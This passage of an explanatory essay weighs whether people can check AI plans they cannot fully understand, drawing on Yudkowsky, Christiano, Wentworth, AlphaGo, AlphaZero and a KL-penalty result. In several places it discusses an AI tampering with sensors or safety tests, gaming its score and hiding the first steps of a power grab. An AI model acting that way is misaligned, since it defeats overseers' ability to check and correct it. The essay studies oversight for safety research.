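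Writing the specification is now the harder part. People can state exactly what it means to sort a list, but not what it means to teach a child well or to run a hospital. Ammann suggests that for subjects such as epidemics and the economy, verification may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. This would help find mistakes, but a consistent model can still predict a plan's effects incorrectly.

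A rule that demanded proof would also forbid many good actions in areas where people know what they want. Doctors in 1950 could say they wanted to relieve pain without harming the patient, but nobody could have proved that aspirin would do so, because nobody had an adequate model of the body.

In the chess example, Arthur could play a queen sacrifice that led to a forced win, and Hugh could accept the proof without following any of the play. But a sacrifice that wins 90% of the time depends on opponents' mistakes, so Arthur would need a model of those opponents that Hugh had reason to believe. Without one, Arthur would be limited to moves that Hugh can judge for himself, and the restriction would again lower his chance of winning by 30 percentage points.

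## Whether plans that people understand can do enough

Arthur loses some games of chess when he is limited to moves that Hugh can judge. Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that a similar limit would stop a powerful AI from doing the job that matters most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he assumes that even if one careful developer builds a safe AI, others will soon build dangerous ones. The careful developer's AI would have to do something drastic enough to prevent this, which he calls a pivotal act. One illustration is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI.

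If people already knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they could do it without the AI. The AI's plan must therefore rely on something they don't know, even if it is only that this series of actions would work. Yudkowsky infers that people could not work out all of the plan's effects from their own knowledge, because those effects would pass through a world they only partly understand. In his words, "There is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

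The argument has a gap, because people can sometimes check an answer they did not know beforehand. Someone who doesn't know a safe's combination can still check a suggested one by trying it. But trying a combination is harmless, whereas a pivotal act might allow only one attempt. Yudkowsky also writes about understanding *all* the effects of a plan, the standard that would have ruled out both chlorine and chloramine in Washington.

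### The air conditioner

Some plans are hard to check because they rely on laws of nature that the overseer has never heard of. The Arbital entry *strong uncontainability* defines an agent as strongly uncontainable if it can use such plans. Even someone who knew the exact plan would not expect it to work without learning further facts.

For example, a person from the tenth century who wants to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but not of an air conditioner. The machine compresses a gas, which makes it hot, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The gas then expands, becomes cold and absorbs heat from the room. Someone who knew nothing about pressure and temperature could study a perfect blueprint and have no reason to expect cold air.

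A chess computer surprises people in a different way. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well as it did. Kasparov couldn't do this, but he knew the rules and could recognise checkmate. In noughts and crosses, an adult can foresee everything even a perfect opponent might do, provided the opponent can affect only the board.

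The real world is probably more like the air conditioner than noughts and crosses, although this varies by field. Human psychology keeps producing surprises, but chemists know enough about ordinary reactions to be confident that none will turn lead into gold, however clever the person or machine designing the reaction.

Explaining a plan might be enough to make an overseer understand it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes showing a medieval observer a sketch of an air conditioner "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it ...". A patient teacher could start with a hand pump, which warms up as it compresses air, and let the observer test each later step. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether people could always learn this way or whether some plans would remain as far beyond them as an air conditioner is beyond a chimpanzee.

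As with chloramine, a complete explanation of the benefit could still leave out a serious harm. Engineers in the 1930s knew exactly why air conditioners worked. Many came to use chlorofluorocarbons, which manufacturers liked because they don't burn and are not very toxic. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Yudkowsky is right that people often can't foresee all the results of a plan, but this was also true of plans the engineers made themselves.

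### Judging a plan and finding one

Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Christiano thinks it conflicts with experience in research and development, where in virtually every field judging work is much easier than producing it. For example, Einstein took about eight years to develop general relativity, but astronomers could test its prediction about starlight during a single eclipse.

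How much this helps depends on how much easier it is to judge a plan than to produce one. If an engineer can check a design in a tenth of the time she would need to produce it, and spends all her time checking, she can approve at most ten times as much work as she could do alone. An AI that works a thousand times faster than she does would spend most of its time waiting for her approval. Christiano hopes to raise this limit by training AIs to make compelling objections to one another's proposals, so that people have to judge only the objections.

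He also doubts that the first very powerful AIs will depend on knowledge people lack. They may transform the world because they are fast and cheap to run, well before they understand most things better than people do. A million copies of a competent chemist could achieve a lot through experiments that any chemist would understand. Christiano expects large projects to consist mainly of smaller tasks with quick feedback, which would also make the projects easier to oversee.

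However, he concedes part of Yudkowsky's point in a footnote. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts so unfamiliar that people could not recognise the tampering, even after examining the proposed actions for a very long time. Some bad actions might also have no recognisable consequences for many years.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. He traces the principle's appeal to a class of mathematical problems, called NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Other problems can be harder to check. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

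One commenter replied that the overseer doesn't need a method that works for every program, because it can ask for a simpler program whenever it can't easily tell that the one it was given will stop. This is a small example of the rule about understanding, and little is lost by following it here because plenty of simple programs stop. Another commenter pointed out that anybody can multiply two large primes, but a person who sees only the product may be unable to tell that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking is easy if whoever multiplied the primes also supplies them.

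Wentworth answered that the difficulty is an adversary, who will look for programs that seem obvious to the overseer but aren't. The first commenter agreed that this makes flaws hard to find, but argued that they are still easy to confirm. An attacker can hide a flaw anywhere in a program, so the overseer has to search all of it, but another AI can do that. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People miss many bugs in code, but if a model points to a line and describes an input that makes it fail, they can easily check whether the model is right.

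A contest in which programmers write malicious code that looks innocent provides some evidence for this. The commenter looked at some entries and found that even a layperson could recognise the trick fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. Wentworth objected that people would rarely notice counterexamples, which are by definition hard to recognise. That is less of a problem in software, where someone who claims to have found a weakness can prove it by breaking into the system, but nobody can safely test a plan for the whole world that way.

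As in debate, a helper that reports no flaws may have failed to find one. It can be even harder to tell whether harmless-looking actions are the first half of a plan to seize power, because that depends on what the AI would do after every possible response.

### Where they disagree

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes most of his disagreement with Christiano to one premise. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks checking solutions is generally easy in some sense. This is a stronger claim than that checking solutions is easier than finding them, because a plan could be far easier to check than to invent and still be too hard for an overseer to check.

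Wentworth has long argued that people overlook serious flaws even in familiar products. His 2022 example was the portable air conditioner with a single hose, which blows some of the room's air outdoors and so draws warm air in through gaps around doors and windows. Buyers feel the cold air from the front and may never realise how much of the cooling they are losing, although nobody has hidden it. If Wentworth is right, an overseer needs expertise just to know what questions to ask, though on Christiano's view a helper can supply them.

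They also differ on how many mistakes people can survive. The commenter who defended easy checking argued that delegating work requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud. An employer who catches half of all frauds will soon identify a dishonest employee. But if a single undetected fraud would be fatal, and the employee tries ten times, the employer has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching every attempt. Yudkowsky has this kind of danger in mind. Christiano's argument is strongest for ordinary research, where an overseer can usually find and correct mistakes.

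### Move 37

Board games are one way to test some of these claims, because the rules are known and the winner is clear. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones.

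Professionals traditionally avoided this kind of move so early in a game because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side. Some commentators thought AlphaGo's move was a mistake. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a person playing it at about 1 in 10,000. The stone turned out to be well placed for later fighting in the centre, and AlphaGo won the game and the match.

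AlphaGo could choose the move because it had learned from the results of a huge number of games against itself. An expert giving foresight approval would have seen the territory AlphaGo was giving up, but probably not the benefit in the centre, and so would have rated the move low. MONA's inventors accept that their method will cause losses of this kind.

But AlphaGo might well have beaten Lee without Move 37. Suppose that on each of 100 turns, an expert considers three moves equally good, and AlphaGo can tell which is best. If the best move is worth an average of a fifth of a point more than the expert's choice, AlphaGo gains 20 points over the game, which is a very large margin between professionals. The expert would have approved every move. An AI can therefore gain a lot by choosing among options that people already consider reasonable, though the expert in this example still wouldn't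 understand how the moves worked together. That is harmless in Go, but in a financial market or a computer network, the damage could come from the combination of actions.

Professional Go players have since learned from programs like AlphaGo. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then improved markedly after AlphaGo appeared. An expert today might rate a move like Move 37 much more highly, but only because AlphaGo was free to play it first.

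### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

AlphaZero's neural network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers compared sequences of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for patterns in the numbers that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept those that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and discarded the concept if the weaker version did not then choose better moves in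 new positions.

The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. They first tried to find the best moves in puzzles built around the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues report the scores without names:

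| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, which suggests that an AI can widen what even the best human experts understand. The grandmasters learned from examples, without any explanation in words. But the percentages imply that each grandmaster worked on only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain amounts to one more puzzle solved. There was also no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

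After the lesson, three of the four grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move more than half the time. An overseer would have an easier task, because it would only have to judge a move the AI had already found. The study doesn't measure how much easier that would be.

It also provides little evidence about ideas that cannot be taught, because the researchers removed those before the grandmasters saw anything. There may be many such ideas. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may represent ideas that people lack, or familiar ideas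 in a form that the method could not detect.

An AI teacher is also easier to trust in chess than in other subjects. AlphaZero's training rewarded it only for the results of games, which gave it no incentive to mislead grandmasters who wanted to learn how to win. A chess move has no effects outside the game, and a grandmaster who learns a bad idea will lose some games and can then abandon it. The grandmasters' success in learning to recognise more good moves therefore doesn't show that experts could learn to recognise hidden harm.

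### When a limit improves the result

Reduced capability is a loss only if the agent would have used it for something people want. The 2026 result by Marklund and colleagues concerns a designer who cannot fully describe what people want. In their example of an AI that runs an electricity grid, describing one acceptable future in full might take a terabyte of data. The AI may be unable to bring about that future, so the designer would have to describe perhaps millions or billions of alternatives. If the designer provides much less information than this, the agent's objective will give high scores to some terrible outcomes, and a capable enough agent will find them.

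This conclusion depends on how much one judgment reveals about others. In the basic proof, knowing that one future is good doesn't help predict whether any other is. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of similar futures with the same value, and argue that the information required could still be enormous. Much less would be needed if a few general principles were enough to judge most cases.

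They then limit the agent with a KL penalty, so that it chooses the mix of plans P that maximises

λ · (expected score) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ is a mix of default plans, chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A higher λ means a looser limit. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the designer provides, there is some objective and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than the defaults. The only condition is that some of the default plans may turn out to be better than others.

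Suppose there are a million equally likely default plans for the grid. Of these, 900,000 change nothing, with a score of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Another 99,999 are real improvements, with a score of 1 and a true value of 0.8. The last plan tampers with the safety tests and has the highest score, 2, but a true value of 0.

| λ | Chance of tampering | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.53 |
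| 5 | 0.14% | 0.78 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.66 |
| 15 | 97% | 0.02 |

The agent's score keeps rising as λ increases, but beyond a certain point the true value falls. Lowering λ from 15 to 5 prevented a disaster, but someone who looked only at the score would conclude that it had halved the agent's performance. The theorem doesn't determine which λ the designer should use, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting an AI also limits the good it can do.

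Their limit depends on distance from the default plans rather than on what anyone understands, so a rule about understanding could do better or worse. Suppose the grid's overseer can follow only one improvement in a hundred and rejects every other plan except those that change nothing. The rule would forbid about 99,000 good plans, but also the tampering. Around 1,000 improvements would remain, so the agent could optimize its score without limit and still achieve a true value of 0.8. If the overseer could not follow any improvements, the true value would stay at 0.5. If the overseer mistakenly believed that it understood the tampering, the true value would fall to 0.

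How much the rule limits what an AI can achieve therefore depends on how good the best plan it still allows is, not on how many plans it excludes. Washington's water engineers, for example, could have understood a proposal to test old lead pipes before the switch, if anyone had suggested it. An AI might likewise find a treatment for a disease that no one knows how to cure, and doctors might be able to understand and test it. Or every effective treatment might depend on biology they could not follow. Nobody can tell which in advance, so people may not know how limiting the rule is until an AI has searched for a plan they can understand.
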